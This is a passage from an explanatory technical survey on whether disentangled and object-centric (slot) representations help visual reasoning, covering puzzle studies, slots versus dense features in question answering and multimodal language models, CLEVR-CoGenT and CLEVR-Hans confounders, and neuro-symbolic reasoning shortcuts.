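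The FactorVAE and BetaVAE scores may have predicted success on the puzzles so well partly because they resemble the puzzles. Both scores use images that share one factor and differ in the rest, and both measure how reliably one can identify the shared factor from the codes. A puzzle solver has to do much the same for each row. It is less clear that these scores would predict success at other tasks, such as counting.

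"Few examples" is also relative here. At 32 puzzles per step, 20,000 steps amount to 640,000 puzzles.

### Why the studies disagree

The large comparison of unsupervised methods, where the random seed mattered so much, had already tested whether disentanglement speeds up learning on a simpler task. A classifier only had to predict the true factors from the code. The researchers measured learning speed by dividing the classifier's accuracy after 100 examples by its accuracy after 10,000. More disentangled codes did not reliably have a higher ratio.

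This conflicts less with the puzzle result than it might seem. A code that gives 40% accuracy after 100 examples and 80% after 10,000 has the same ratio between the two accuracies as one that gives 50% and 100%, although the second code is more accurate at both sizes. On some of the datasets, more disentangled codes were associated with higher accuracy. The classifier also never had to compare factors across pictures, which separate factors should make easier.

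Locatello and colleagues later repeated the puzzle experiment with codes learned from pairs of images. Disentanglement again helped only when the solvers had been trained on few puzzles.

A more serious challenge came in 2024 from Nai, Wen and colleagues, in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*. They suspected that the benefit came from another property that tends to accompany disentanglement. To the 360 VAEs they added 360 encoders trained with BYOL, a method that learns to give similar codes to two altered copies of the same image. Nothing in BYOL encourages separate factors. Each encoder supplied codes to five WReNs and five transformers (the type of network behind current language models), for a total of 7,200 solvers. The table shows the best encoder of each kind:

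| | Disentanglement score | Accuracy with WReN | Accuracy with transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes, VAE | 0.60–0.68 | 84.8% | 87.0% |
| 3D shapes, BYOL | 0.12–0.13 | 87.1% | 88.0% |
| Flat shapes, VAE | 0.29 | 68.7% | 66.4% |
| Flat shapes, BYOL | 0.13 | 72.2% | 78.1% |

The BYOL codes were much less disentangled but led to slightly higher accuracy, and on the 3D shapes the solvers learned about as fast from them.

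The best predictor of accuracy was usually how well a simple linear classifier could read the factors from the code. For WReNs on VAE codes of the 3D shapes, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.86 with accuracy after 10,000 steps, compared with 0.57 for the FactorVAE score. (A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.) Nai and colleagues argue that the earlier puzzle study made disentanglement look more important than it was by underestimating how well such a classifier could do.

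They also compared codes that were about equally easy to read in this way. From each code's disentanglement score, they subtracted the average score of the five codes with the closest classifier accuracy. After 1,000 steps, this adjustment lowered the FactorVAE score's correlation with puzzle accuracy from 0.56 to 0.26. By 5,000 steps, the adjusted correlation was 0.10. Disentanglement therefore had a small benefit of its own, which lasted only roughly the first 2,000 steps, or 64,000 puzzles.

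The property that mattered most, which Nai and colleagues call informativeness, is closer to explicitness, because a linear classifier finds only information that is easy to extract. The evenly mixed code from earlier, with *a* = *s* + *r* and *b* = *s* − *r*, is explicit but not disentangled. The first layer of a neural network can learn to undo this mixing, but it needs some examples to do so, which would explain why separate factors help only at first.

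Unlike the network, a person who inspects the mixed code has no indication that adding *a* and *b* gives the size. Codes that are equally good for solving puzzles can therefore differ greatly in readability, which the puzzle experiments do not measure.

### Slots and small question-answering networks

Each picture in the puzzles contains one object. In question answering, the network also has to keep several objects apart, which slots are meant to do. Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues (2024) compared 15 types of representation in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering*, using three synthetic datasets and two collections of photographs. The synthetic datasets were CLEVR scenes with at most six objects, the textured scenes of CLEVRTex, and images of several flat shapes. The photographs came from GQA and VQA-v2, a more balanced successor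 to the first VQA dataset.

They fed the vectors for the image and the question into a transformer with 2, 5 or 15 layers, which chose from a fixed list of answers. They trained 684 such networks. The image vectors came from three main sources:

- foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on huge collections of data. One of them, DINOv2, describes an image with a grid of vectors, one per patch. Such patch-by-patch descriptions are called dense features.
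- slot models such as MONet and Slot Attention
- a VAE that describes the whole image with a single vector

With the largest transformer, the foundation models did about as well as the best slot models or slightly better without being adapted to these datasets, but they usually needed more computation. The clearest comparison is between DINOv2 and DINOSAURv2, which uses Slot Attention to compress DINOv2's features into slots. With a two-layer transformer, DINOSAURv2 was more accurate on CLEVRTex, the flat shapes and GQA. With five layers, DINOv2 nearly matched it. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues conclude that the dense features contain the necessary information in a less explicit form, so a larger network has to extract it. This is much the same explanation as for the puzzles, except that here slots reduce the number of layers needed rather than the number of examples. On CLEVR, however, DINOSAURv2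 did slightly worse than DINOv2, probably because it was very sensitive to its training settings.

The single-vector VAE codes performed much worse. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues gave them a 20-layer transformer, eight times as many images and five times as many training steps, but they still did worse than Slot Attention with a two-layer transformer. A single code for a whole scene seems poorly suited to questions about individual objects. This also limits what we can conclude about question answering from the puzzle results, which came from codes of the same general kind.

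The study offers less support for the idea that slots need fewer examples. When the number of images of flat shapes rose from 40,000 to 320,000, most representations improved by similar amounts, cutting errors by about 20–40%. But even the smaller set had well over a million questions, so it hardly tested learning from little data. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, did find such an advantage for slots on questions about new combinations of attributes. Slots did better when images, variety or computation were limited, and dense features could match or overtake them when all three were plentiful.

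The foundation models were trained on far more images than the slot models, so the comparison isolates the effect of slots only where both representations come from DINOv2. The VQA-v2 questions were also limited to those whose answer was yes, no or a number up to 14.

### Slots and large language models

Dev, Sahdev and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Slots*, replaced the small transformer with a pretrained language model. A small network first learns to translate image vectors into a form that the language model can use, and then the two train together on a large set of questions and instructions about images. The result can answer freely instead of choosing from a list. With DINOv2 and the language model Phi-4, dense features were clearly better than slots:

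| | GQA | POPE | CV-Bench | RefCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense features | 61.9 | 86.8 | 62.9 | 65.5 |
| DINOSAURv2 slots | 53.7 | 81.8 | 57.8 | 31.0 |
| FT-DINO slots | 54.3 | 82.5 | 55.5 | 43.9 |
| GLASS slots | 53.4 | 81.6 | 57.3 | 39.3 |

POPE tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in the image, CV-Bench tests counting and spatial judgement, and RefCOCO tests whether a model can locate the object described by a phrase. The gap is largest on RefCOCO, where exact position matters most. On GQA, the slots built on DINOv2 do no better than the 54.4 scored by the dense features of its predecessor, DINOv1.

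The loss was greater with a stronger language model. On MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning, DINOSAURv2's slots scored 127 points below dense features with a language model of 0.5 billion parameters, and 253 points below with one of 7 billion. This is consistent with the results for small transformers. A more capable network benefits less from simplified input and can make better use of the details that simplification removes.

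Dev and colleagues write that slots "consistently underperform" dense features, but their results include exceptions. With the smallest language model, GLASS scored 46.7 on CV-Bench, compared with 44.3 for dense features. Slots were also sometimes better at judging distances. Slots still did worse overall, but these exceptions suggest that the information slots lose matters more for some questions than for others.

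### Where the information goes

A slot model could lose information in two places. It has to divide the image into a few regions, and it has to describe each region with one learned vector. To separate these steps, Dev and colleagues kept the regions and replaced the learned vectors. If region *j* covers the set of patches *M*ⱼ, and *f*ᵢ is the DINOv2 vector for patch *i*, the replacement is the plain average

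*z*ⱼ = (1 / |*M*ⱼ|) Σ *f*ᵢ, summed over the patches *i* in *M*ⱼ

Suppose one region covers the red cube and spans 20 patches. The language model then receives the average of those 20 vectors instead of the slot. The number of vectors and the regions stay the same, so if the averages work better, the fault should lie in how the slot model describes its regions. With seven slots and the language model Vicuna, the scores were:

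| | MME | POPE | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All DINOv2 patches | 1,661 | 86.8 | 59.2 |
| FT-DINO, slots | 1,436 | 82.3 | 55.5 |
| FT-DINO, averaged patches | 1,614 | 83.0 | 58.5 |
| DINOSAURv2, slots | 1,510 | 82.6 | 56.5 |
| DINOSAURv2, averaged patches | 1,537 | 82.4 | 56.2 |

For FT-DINO, averaging recovers about four fifths of the loss on MME and CV-Bench, but only about a seventh on POPE. A linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the object in each region also rose from 49% to 61%. Dev and colleagues take this as evidence that the slot encoding itself discards information.

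The results for DINOSAURv2 do not fit this explanation well. Averaging changed its scores very little, and the linear classifier was right 63% of the time with either kind of vector. Fine-tuning may explain the difference. FT-DINO continues to train DINOv2 while it learns its slots, whereas the averages come from the original DINOv2. Replacing FT-DINO's slots with averages therefore removes the effects of both the slot encoding and the extra training, and either could be to blame. For DINOSAURv2, most of the loss seems to occur when hundreds of patches become seven vectors, however the model computes those vectors.

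Raising FT-DINO's number of slots from 7 to 64 and 144 improved its scores only slightly and unevenly. On POPE, it scored 82.3 with 7 slots, 83.7 with 64 and 83.2 with 144. Dev and colleagues conclude that the number of slots is not the main problem. However, FT-DINO was trained with seven slots, so the experiment doesn't show how a model trained with 144 would perform.

The same table shows that better regions help. FT-DINO divides images into objects much better than DINOSAURv2, and when both use averaged patches, FT-DINO's regions give higher scores on all three tests. When FT-DINO used its slots instead, its better regions helped little because the slots represented them poorly.

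Dev and colleagues also question whether slots are needed to find objects. They trained a small classifier to predict from two DINOv2 patch vectors whether the patches belong to the same object. For small objects, the classifier was right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for FT-DINO's slots. For large objects, FT-DINO's slots did better, with 75% compared with 71%. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on labelled object outlines, which the slot models did not have. Still, its results show that the dense DINOv2 features already contain much of the information about which patches belong together.

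### Similar numbers, different conclusions

Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, independently ran a very similar experiment and were more positive about slots. With the language model Phi-2, dense DINOv2 features scored 57.8% on GQA, and the slot models scored between 49.7% and 53.9%. They call the slots competitive because seven vectors replace 196.

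Both descriptions are reasonable, since one is about accuracy and the other about accuracy for a given number of vectors. When random noise replaced the image vectors, the language model got 38.2% of the GQA questions right. The image thus added 19.6 points with dense features and between 11.5 and 15.7 points with slots. Seven slot vectors preserved roughly 60–80% of the benefit of seeing the image. That is a large share for so few vectors, but the loss is still considerable.

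Singh and colleagues also looked for tasks where slots might have an advantage. They report that slots did well on counting questions about imagined changes, such as how many cups there would be if someone removed two. With Phi-2, the best slot model scored 39.1% and dense features scored 37.0%. But with the larger Qwen2-7B, dense features led 45.7% to 42.3%, so the advantage may depend on a weak language model.

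Slots did clearly worse than dense features at telling a correct caption from one with a swapped attribute or an added or replaced object. Slot models scored 68–77% with Phi-2, compared with 82% for dense features. This is disappointing because keeping objects and their attributes together is one of the main reasons for using slots.

The two studies also differ on whether finding objects well improves a model's answers. Singh and colleagues found that the usual scores for finding objects hardly predicted how well a model answered questions. Across four models built on DINOv2, the rank correlation was −0.2. FT-DINO found objects best but answered general questions worst, and Singh and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on a fairly small dataset had damaged its features. Dev and colleagues found that better regions did improve the answers when the models used the same features. These findings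 are compatible, because a model that finds objects well may have other weaknesses that cancel the benefit.

Neither study shows that slots must lose this much. Most of the slot models were trained to reconstruct images or image features, without any language. *Slot-MLLM* (2025) reports that slots optimised for reconstruction are not good enough for a multimodal language model, but that slots adapted to language supervision give competitive results. Singh and colleagues got better results from slots trained to reconstruct several kinds of features at once, although these still did not match dense features on GQA.

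Singh and colleagues also tested whether a correct answer comes from the right slot. They used GQA questions for which the relevant objects are known, and estimated each slot's influence by how much a small change in it would change the answer. For a question involving *K* objects, they took the *K* most influential slots and measured how much their regions overlap with the true objects. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, and a wrong answer scores 0.

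With Phi-2, the slot models answered 60–68% of these questions correctly, but their average score on the combined test was only 11.5–13.9%. The average overlap on the questions they got right was therefore about 0.2. It rose to 0.5–0.6 when the measure ignored which slots had influenced the answer. The slots often covered the right objects, but the answers seemed to depend largely on other slots. For "What colour is the cube left of the blue sphere?", a model might have a slot that covers the cube but still get "red" from another slot. The exact figures depend on the method used to estimate influence. A second method gave even lower scores but ranked the models similarly.

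## Do attributes stay separate when the training images correlate them?

Attributes often do not stay separate when the training images correlate them. If the images contain red cylinders but no red cubes, a model can learn to use redness as a sign of a cylinder, and high accuracy on similar images will not reveal this. The correlation can cause errors in perception, so that the scene table lists a red cube as a cylinder. Even when the table is correct, the correlation can distort the rule applied to it, so that colour affects an answer that should depend only on shape.

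### Cubes and cylinders that swap colours

CLEVR-CoGenT, a variant of CLEVR, tests perception by restricting the colours of two shapes:

| | Split A | Split B |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes | grey, blue, brown, yellow | red, green, purple, cyan |
| Cylinders | red, green, purple, cyan | grey, blue, brown, yellow |
| Spheres | any colour | any colour |

Yi and colleagues compared systems that had trained only on split A:

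| | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 98.3% | 78.8% |
| TbD | 98.8% | 75.4% |
| IEP | 96.6% | 73.7% |
| NS-VQA | 99.8% | 63.9% |

FiLM is an end-to-end network in which the question rescales the image features, while TbD, like IEP, runs programs made of neural modules. NS-VQA was the best of the four on split A and the worst on split B. An older attention network scored 80.3% on split A but beat NS-VQA on split B, with 68.7%.

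The cause was that NS-VQA's attribute network had learned to recognise shapes by their colour. A network that can recognise spheres could correctly label the shape of every other object in split A by its colour, but the same network would get every cube and cylinder in split B wrong.

The example scene contains two of the missing combinations, a red cube and a blue cylinder. In this extreme case, the table would list the red cube as a cylinder and the blue cylinder as a cube. To answer "What colour is the cube left of the blue sphere?", the program would find the two objects left of the sphere, keep the supposed cube and return "blue". Every step of the trace would be correct given the table. The system would still correctly answer "one" to "How many cubes are there?", because the two errors cancel out.

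It is less clear why NS-VQA fell further than the other networks. This may be because its table keeps a single label for each attribute, whereas the others pass on graded features, so weak evidence of a flat face can still affect the answer in those networks. Another possible reason is that NS-VQA's scene parser learned from only 4,000 images, while split A has 70,000. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

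### Finding and repairing the fault

The modular design made the fault easy to locate. Yi and colleagues kept the question parser trained on split A but paired it with a scene parser trained on ordinary CLEVR images, where every shape comes in every colour. Accuracy on split B rose to 99.7%, which ruled out the question parser and the executor as the cause. They then trained a separate shape network on grey-scale images, and this system reached 98.4% on split B without training on any images from it. This confirms that colour had caused the original network's errors.

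They also tried further training on labelled images:

| Scene parser | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 99.8% | 63.9% |
| Then trained on B | 64.9% | 98.9% |
| Then trained on A and B together | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Shape from grey-scale images | 99.6% | 98.4% |

Training on split B alone seems to have merely reversed the bias, although testing only on split B would have made it look fixed. The mixture of 4,000 images from A and 1,000 from B worked on both splits. It required new object labels but no new questions or programs, which is an advantage of separating perception from reasoning.

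The scene table alone did not reveal the problem. On split A, almost all its entries were correct, and colour and shape had separate columns. On split B, a person could see that a red cube was listed as a cylinder, but could not tell why from that one entry. To find the cause, they would have to notice that the errors followed colour or run experiments like these, and either would require images that break the correlation.

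The grey-scale repair also depends on knowing which attribute causes the problem and being able to remove it. Removing colour from an image leaves the shapes visible. If the training images had instead linked shape to material, no equally simple filter would have removed the shine while keeping the edges.

Du, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA*, try to separate attributes without being told which ones are correlated. Their system, DEAL, describes each object with five vectors. During training it keeps one vector *z*ᵢ, replaces the others with vectors from other examples, decodes the mixture and encodes it again. If *ẑ*ᵢ is the vector that comes back, the penalty is

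‖*ẑ*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ‖²

so changes elsewhere should leave the vector as it was. DEAL also swaps some vectors between two training examples and requires the network's output to move from one example's output towards the other's, in proportion to the change. This gives the network practice with combinations that the images lack.

DEAL scored 88.2% on split B, well above NS-VQA's 63.9% but about ten points below the grey-scale repair. LXMERT, the early vision-language model, scored 86.7%, and MDETR, which had trained on 1.3 million pairs of images and text, scored 76.7%. The penalty does not guarantee one attribute per vector, because a vector that stored colour and shape together could go through the procedure unchanged as long as the other vectors did not affect it. DEAL's answer also comes from a neural network, so there is no program to inspect.

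### A correct table and a wrong rule

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, studied what happens when perception works and the rule goes wrong. They built a dataset called CLEVR-Hans, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic. A model has to sort images into classes instead of answering questions, but the classes depend on the same attributes. The smaller version has three:

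| Class | Defining objects | Added regularity in training and validation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a large cube and a large cylinder | the large cube is always grey |
| 2 | a small sphere and a small metal cube | the small sphere is always metal |
| 3 | a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | none |

These added regularities are confounders, which correlate with the class but do not define it. In the test images, the large cube can have any colour and the small sphere can be metal or rubber. A model that has learned to look for a large grey cube will therefore do well in validation and badly in the test. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) measures robustness to shortcuts by the difference between validation and test accuracy.

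In Stammer and colleagues' system, Slot Attention finds the objects and predicts their attributes to produce a scene table. Slot Attention was trained with labels on the original CLEVR images, where large cubes come in all colours, so its training images did not correlate "grey" with "cube". A Set Transformer, a neural network whose output does not depend on the order of the objects, then computes the class from the table. A person can read the table but not the rule that determines the class, because that rule is spread over the Set Transformer's weights.

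To find out which entries the rule uses, Stammer and colleagues apply integrated gradients. This method starts from a table of zeros, raises all the entries together to their actual values, and adds up how strongly the class score responds to each one along the way. If *g* is the score and *z*ⱼ an entry in the table, its importance is

IGⱼ(*z*) = *z*ⱼ ∫₀¹ ∂*g*(α*z*)/∂*z*ⱼ dα

Suppose the score for class 1 were the product of a cube's "large" and "grey" entries, both equal to 1. When both entries are a fraction α of the way from 0 to 1, the slope for each is α, and the integral of α from 0 to 1 is ½. The method gives "large" and "grey" an importance of ½ each and all other entries 0. A person who knows that colour should not matter can see from this that the score wrongly depends on it.

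A heat map over the pixels could not show this, because the greyness and the cube occupy the same place in the image. The importances do not show the whole rule either. If the score were the average of the two entries instead of their product, each entry would still have an importance of ½, even though a large red cube would then get half the full score instead of zero.

### Telling a model what to ignore

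Once a person has seen that the model uses "grey", they can forbid it. Stammer and colleagues mark the forbidden entries with *A*ⱼ = 1 and all others with 0, and add a penalty to the training objective:

λ Σⱼ (*A*ⱼ · ∂/∂*z*ⱼ Σₖ log *ŷ*ₖ)²

Here *ŷ*ₖ is the predicted probability of class *k*, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and training sums the penalty over all images. The penalty grows when a small change in a forbidden entry would change the sum of the log-probabilities. One rule can thus cover the whole dataset. Stammer and colleagues give "never focus on the color" as an example of feedback, but that rule would be too broad here because class 3 is defined by blue and yellow. In the experiment they forbade only grey.

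They also tested more detailed feedback, which marks the entries that should matter in each image and penalises the squared difference between these marks and the model's explanation. For comparison, they gave an ordinary image network the outlines of the relevant objects and trained its heat maps to match:

| | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Image network | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| Image network, shown the relevant objects | 99.7% | 70.8% |
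| Table and Set Transformer | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| The same, forbidden to use grey | – | 83.3% |
| The same, given the full class rules | 100.0% | 91.3% |

Showing the image network where to look made almost no difference, since it could already use the colour of the right object. The system with a table did better from the start, but its test accuracy was 17 points below its validation accuracy. A correct table with separate columns therefore did not prevent the shortcut, though it did let a person identify it.

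The full rules gave the largest improvement, but they require a user who already knows the answer. Someone who can mark the right attributes in every training image could probably write the rule as a short program and run it on the table. Stammer and colleagues simulated this user rather than recruiting people. The corrected system became nearly perfect when it received the true attributes, so some of its remaining errors came from perception.

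Forbidding grey is closer to what a real user might do. It raised accuracy on class 1 from 53.0% to 83.5%, but raised accuracy over all three classes by less than two points. The classes are equally large, so accuracy on the other two must have fallen by about 13 points on average. The results varied considerably between runs, but the correction seems to have moved many of the errors to other classes instead of removing them.

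The seven-class version was easier. The uncorrected system scored 91.0% on the test, and the full rules raised this to 95.0%. Stammer and colleagues suggest that with more classes, large grey cubes appear more often in images of other classes, which makes grey a less useful clue.

Later experiments showed the same weakness. In *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025), a neuro-symbolic concept learner did worse in the test than in validation. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025) reports that NEUMANN, which learns explicit logical rules, avoids the confounders. However, no training image contradicts a rule that includes "grey", so NEUMANN's carefully designed background knowledge may explain much of its success.

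### Learning factors from correlated images

The perception modules in these experiments learned from labelled objects. Without labels, correlation creates a further problem because the usual training objective favours a code that mixes the attributes. If the size *s* and redness *r* from the earlier rotation example have a correlation of 0.8, a code that stores them separately does not fit the data, because a VAE's prior treats the numbers in its code as independent. The rotated code, which stores the scaled sum *u* and difference *v*, does fit. These have variances of 1.8 and 0.2 and a covariance of 0, and after rescaling they follow independent bell curves, matching the prior. A VAE with the separate code would generate small red objects and large pale ones more often than they occur in the data, and its average log-likelihood would be at least 0.51 below the best possible value.

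Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. If the true factors are correlated and the prior treats the numbers in the code as independent, only an entangled code can match the data perfectly. This is worse for disentanglement than the impossibility theorem for independent factors, where a disentangled code fits the data as well as the entangled ones.

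They then trained 4,260 models to see whether the preferences built into the usual methods could overcome this. In one set of 3D shape images, larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles. When the correlation was strong, one number in the code typically followed size and angle as they rose together, and another followed deviations from that pattern, much like *u* and *v*. On a scale where higher means more entangled, size and angle scored 0.38, compared with 0.09 for a typical uncorrelated pair. When size and angle varied independently, they scored 0.08. The usual disentanglement scores, computed over all factors, did not reveal the problem.

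A little extra information helped considerably. A linear correction using 100 labelled images reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 reduced it only slightly further, to 0.15. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor often gave perfect disentanglement, even though the pairs preserved the overall correlation.

### Combinations missing from the training images

Researchers long hoped that a disentangled code would handle new combinations of familiar attributes. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) argued that a model that has learned the separate factors should be able to recombine them. Some early results supported this. In *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018), a model could redraw handwritten digits with combinations of stroke and width that were not in its training data.

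Redrawing an image is weak evidence, though. One of Träuble and colleagues' models also reconstructed objects with unseen combinations of size and angle, although its code mixed the two. Mahon and colleagues point out that a network could redraw an image by roughly copying it, and therefore tested recognition instead. They removed every image with a particular combination of shape and size, trained a model on the rest, and then trained a classifier to read shape and size from the code. The table shows how often the classifier got both right on 3D shapes, adjusted so that guessing scores 0:

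| | Random test images | Missing combinations |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 99.9% | 14.8% |
| FactorVAE | 98.1% | 6.4% |
| PartedVAE, with some labels | 88.9% | 30.3% |
| MTD, with full labels | 100.0% | 0.0% |

On two other datasets, most results were close to guessing. Labels for the factors did not solve the problem by themselves, as MTD shows.

Researchers disagree about whether more disentanglement helps. Montero and colleagues found no relation between disentanglement and success on new combinations, but they judged success by the images the decoder produced. Mahon and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between their own disentanglement score and recognition accuracy on 3D shapes, and positive correlations for the other common scores. Almost every model failed on the other two datasets, so this evidence comes mainly from one set of simple images. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured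 Representations* (2023) reports that encoders were unreliable on unfamiliar images regardless of how disentangled their codes were. Given a cube in an unfamiliar colour, the model redrew it in a colour from its training set.

In *Vector-based Representation is the Key*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) blame the usual practice of storing each factor in a single number. They gave each factor a vector instead and trained a simple classifier on 500 labelled images. On 3D shapes, the classifier's accuracy rose from 39% to 96% with FactorVAE and from 47% to 98% with β-TCVAE, a related method.

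These gains may come more from the larger code's extra capacity than from better separation of factors. The accuracy of β-TCVAE rose even as its disentanglement score fell from 0.65 to 0.31. A plain autoencoder, which is not trained to separate factors, also improved when its code became larger.

Yang and colleagues' test was also much easier than the one Mahon and colleagues used. They trained on a random tenth of the images, about 48,000, so almost every pairing of a shape with a colour or size must have appeared many times, and only the full combinations of six factors were new. Mahon and colleagues' models also did very well on random test images and failed only when a whole pairing was missing from the training images, as it is in CLEVR-CoGenT. The 96% is therefore weak evidence of whether a network trained on split A would recognise a red cube.

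In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder, without an encoder, to draw a bright spot from its exact coordinates *x* and *y*, given as separate inputs. No training image had the spot in a central square of the picture, but every value of *x* and every value of *y* appeared in some training image.

The decoder still failed in the missing square. When it was asked to draw a spot there, it typically drew several, as if it had overlaid training images with the right *x* on others with the right *y*. Measurements inside the network showed that its layers gradually mixed the two coordinates again. Separating the inputs was not enough, because nothing in the training made the later layers keep them separate.

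Two changes helped. In one, each coordinate first produced its own two-dimensional map, and a penalty kept these maps simple. In the other, Liang and colleagues added images of single stripes, which show one coordinate without the other. A network trained only on stripes drew a cross at the right place, and after a few examples of spots, it drew a spot there instead. For pictures *N* pixels wide, the number of training images needed grew roughly in proportion to *N* with stripes and to *N*³ with spots alone. Liang and colleagues stress that this is a toy task and that the changes may not carry over directly to realistic images.

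NS-VQA's executor avoids this failure because `filter_color[red]` and `filter_shape[cube]` each read one column of the table. Applying one after the other finds a red cube even if the training images contained none. This is why the question parser trained on split A could reach 99.7% on split B once it was paired with a sound scene parser. However, the network that fills in the table still has to recognise the red cube.

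## Can a system answer correctly while its symbols mean the wrong thing?

Yes, and for some tasks neither more data nor longer training will prevent it. When NS-VQA mistook cubes for cylinders, it gave wrong answers once the colours changed, but a system can also use wrong symbols on the images it learned from and still answer every question correctly. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) call this a reasoning shortcut in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. Their example is a self-driving car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. If its network reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian, the car still stops every time it should. But the reason it displays is wrong, and the mistake becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency.

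### The formal definition

Let *g* stand for the true concepts in an image *x*, such as the colour and shape of each object. A perception network gives a probability *p*(*c* | *x*) to every combination of concepts *c*, and fixed rules compute the answer *y* from *c*. The probability of an answer is then

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ_c *p*(*y* | *c*) *p*(*c* | *x*)

Training uses only images and answers, and maximises the average of log *p*(*y* | *x*). A reasoning shortcut is a distribution *p*(*c* | *x*) that reaches this maximum on the training set but does not match the true concepts.

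The first condition separates shortcuts from ordinary errors. If wrong concepts lead to wrong answers, more training or more examples can correct them. A shortcut already maximizes the training objective, so it leaves no error to correct. Shortcuts also don't require faulty rules or noisy data. Marconato and colleagues assume that the rules are right and that the image determines the concepts, and shortcuts still occur.

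### Thirteen trillion vocabularies

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, collected tasks that are prone to shortcuts. Their collection, rsbench, includes CLE4EVR, which has scenes like CLEVR's but with ten colours and ten shapes. The system has to decide whether an image is positive, which means that at least two objects share both colour and shape:

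there are objects *i* ≠ *j* with colour(*i*) = colour(*j*) and shape(*i*) = shape(*j*)

If we rename the colours in any way that gives no two the same name, and write π(red) for the new name of red, then π(colour(*i*)) = π(colour(*j*)) exactly when colour(*i*) = colour(*j*). Renaming therefore doesn't change which objects match in colour, and the same is true of shapes. The answer stays the same for every possible image, including images outside the training set.

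There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to assign ten names to ten colours, and the same number for the shapes. So 10! × 10!, or about 13.2 trillion, vocabularies fit the answers perfectly, but only one is correct.

An image of two red cubes might produce a table with two green cones. The trace would show that the two objects match, and the answer would be right. Anyone who compared the table with the image would notice the error, but the accuracy score wouldn't reveal it. The size and material columns are even less reliable because the rule never uses them, so the network could fill them in at random.

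All of these vocabularies can be perfectly disentangled. Repainting a cube changes only its colour entry, but the entry has the wrong name both before and after.

Bortolotti and colleagues write that once the training images include every colour and shape, the only remaining shortcuts are those that give one object's attributes to another. By the renaming argument, this is true only if something else fixes the names, such as labels for some of the objects. They are right that gaps in the training images allow more shortcuts. If pink rings and grey spheres never appear together, for example, the network can give them the same description, because no training image would expose the error.

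### Questions that fix the names

When the question is "What colour is it?", however, a system that calls red things green will answer "green" for a red cube, and training will correct it. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) give the general condition in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of research on shortcuts. Perfect answers require correct concepts if the rules turn every combination of concepts into a different answer, but when several combinations lead to the same answer, the answers alone don't show which one the system used.

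The table shows this reasoning applied to CLEVR-style questions, assuming that the scenes vary freely and the network describes each object separately.

| Question | What the answers fix | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| What colour is it? (one object) | the name of every colour | shapes, sizes, materials |
| How many red things are there? | "red" | the other colours |
| What shape is the red thing? | "red" and the name of every shape | the other colours |
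| Is the cube the same colour as the sphere? | which colours count as the same | the colour names, and which of the two shapes is the cube |
| Do any two things share colour and shape? | which colours and shapes count as the same | the names of all colours and shapes |

In the fourth row, swapping "cube" and "sphere" doesn't change the answer, because whether the two shapes have the same colour doesn't depend on which is named first. Further questions comparing the cube with a cylinder would settle which shape is which.

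CLEVR includes questions that ask directly for an object's colour, shape, size or material, but none that ask directly for a spatial relation. This probably explains why NS-CL learned the four attributes almost perfectly without labels, and the relations less well. A system trained only on comparison questions could have answered them as accurately as NS-CL while learning a useless vocabulary.

Even a direct question cannot establish what a symbol represents if the scenes do not vary enough. For example, if size and material always go together in training, we cannot tell from the answers whether the "metal" entry represents material or size.

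### Four causes and a count

Marconato and colleagues also count the shortcuts. A rule β turns concepts into an answer, and a mapping α turns the true concepts into the ones the network predicts. A mapping fits the data if β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every combination *g* of true concepts in the training set. The number of shortcuts is the number of mappings that fit, minus one for the correct mapping. This count includes only networks that always predict the same concepts for the same true ones, but networks that mix several such mappings can also be shortcuts.

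Four things affect the count:

- **The rules.** For two concepts that are each 0 or 1, the rule *y* = 2*c*₁ + *c*₂ gives each of the four combinations its own answer, so there are no shortcuts. The rule "*c*₁ or *c*₂" gives three of them the same answer.
- **The training data.** Suppose a system learns to read handwritten digits from just two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 3 + 5 = 8 leaves only the correct reading.
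- **The training objective.** An extra term can penalise mappings that the answers alone would accept.
- **The architecture.** The network may be unable to learn some mappings at all.

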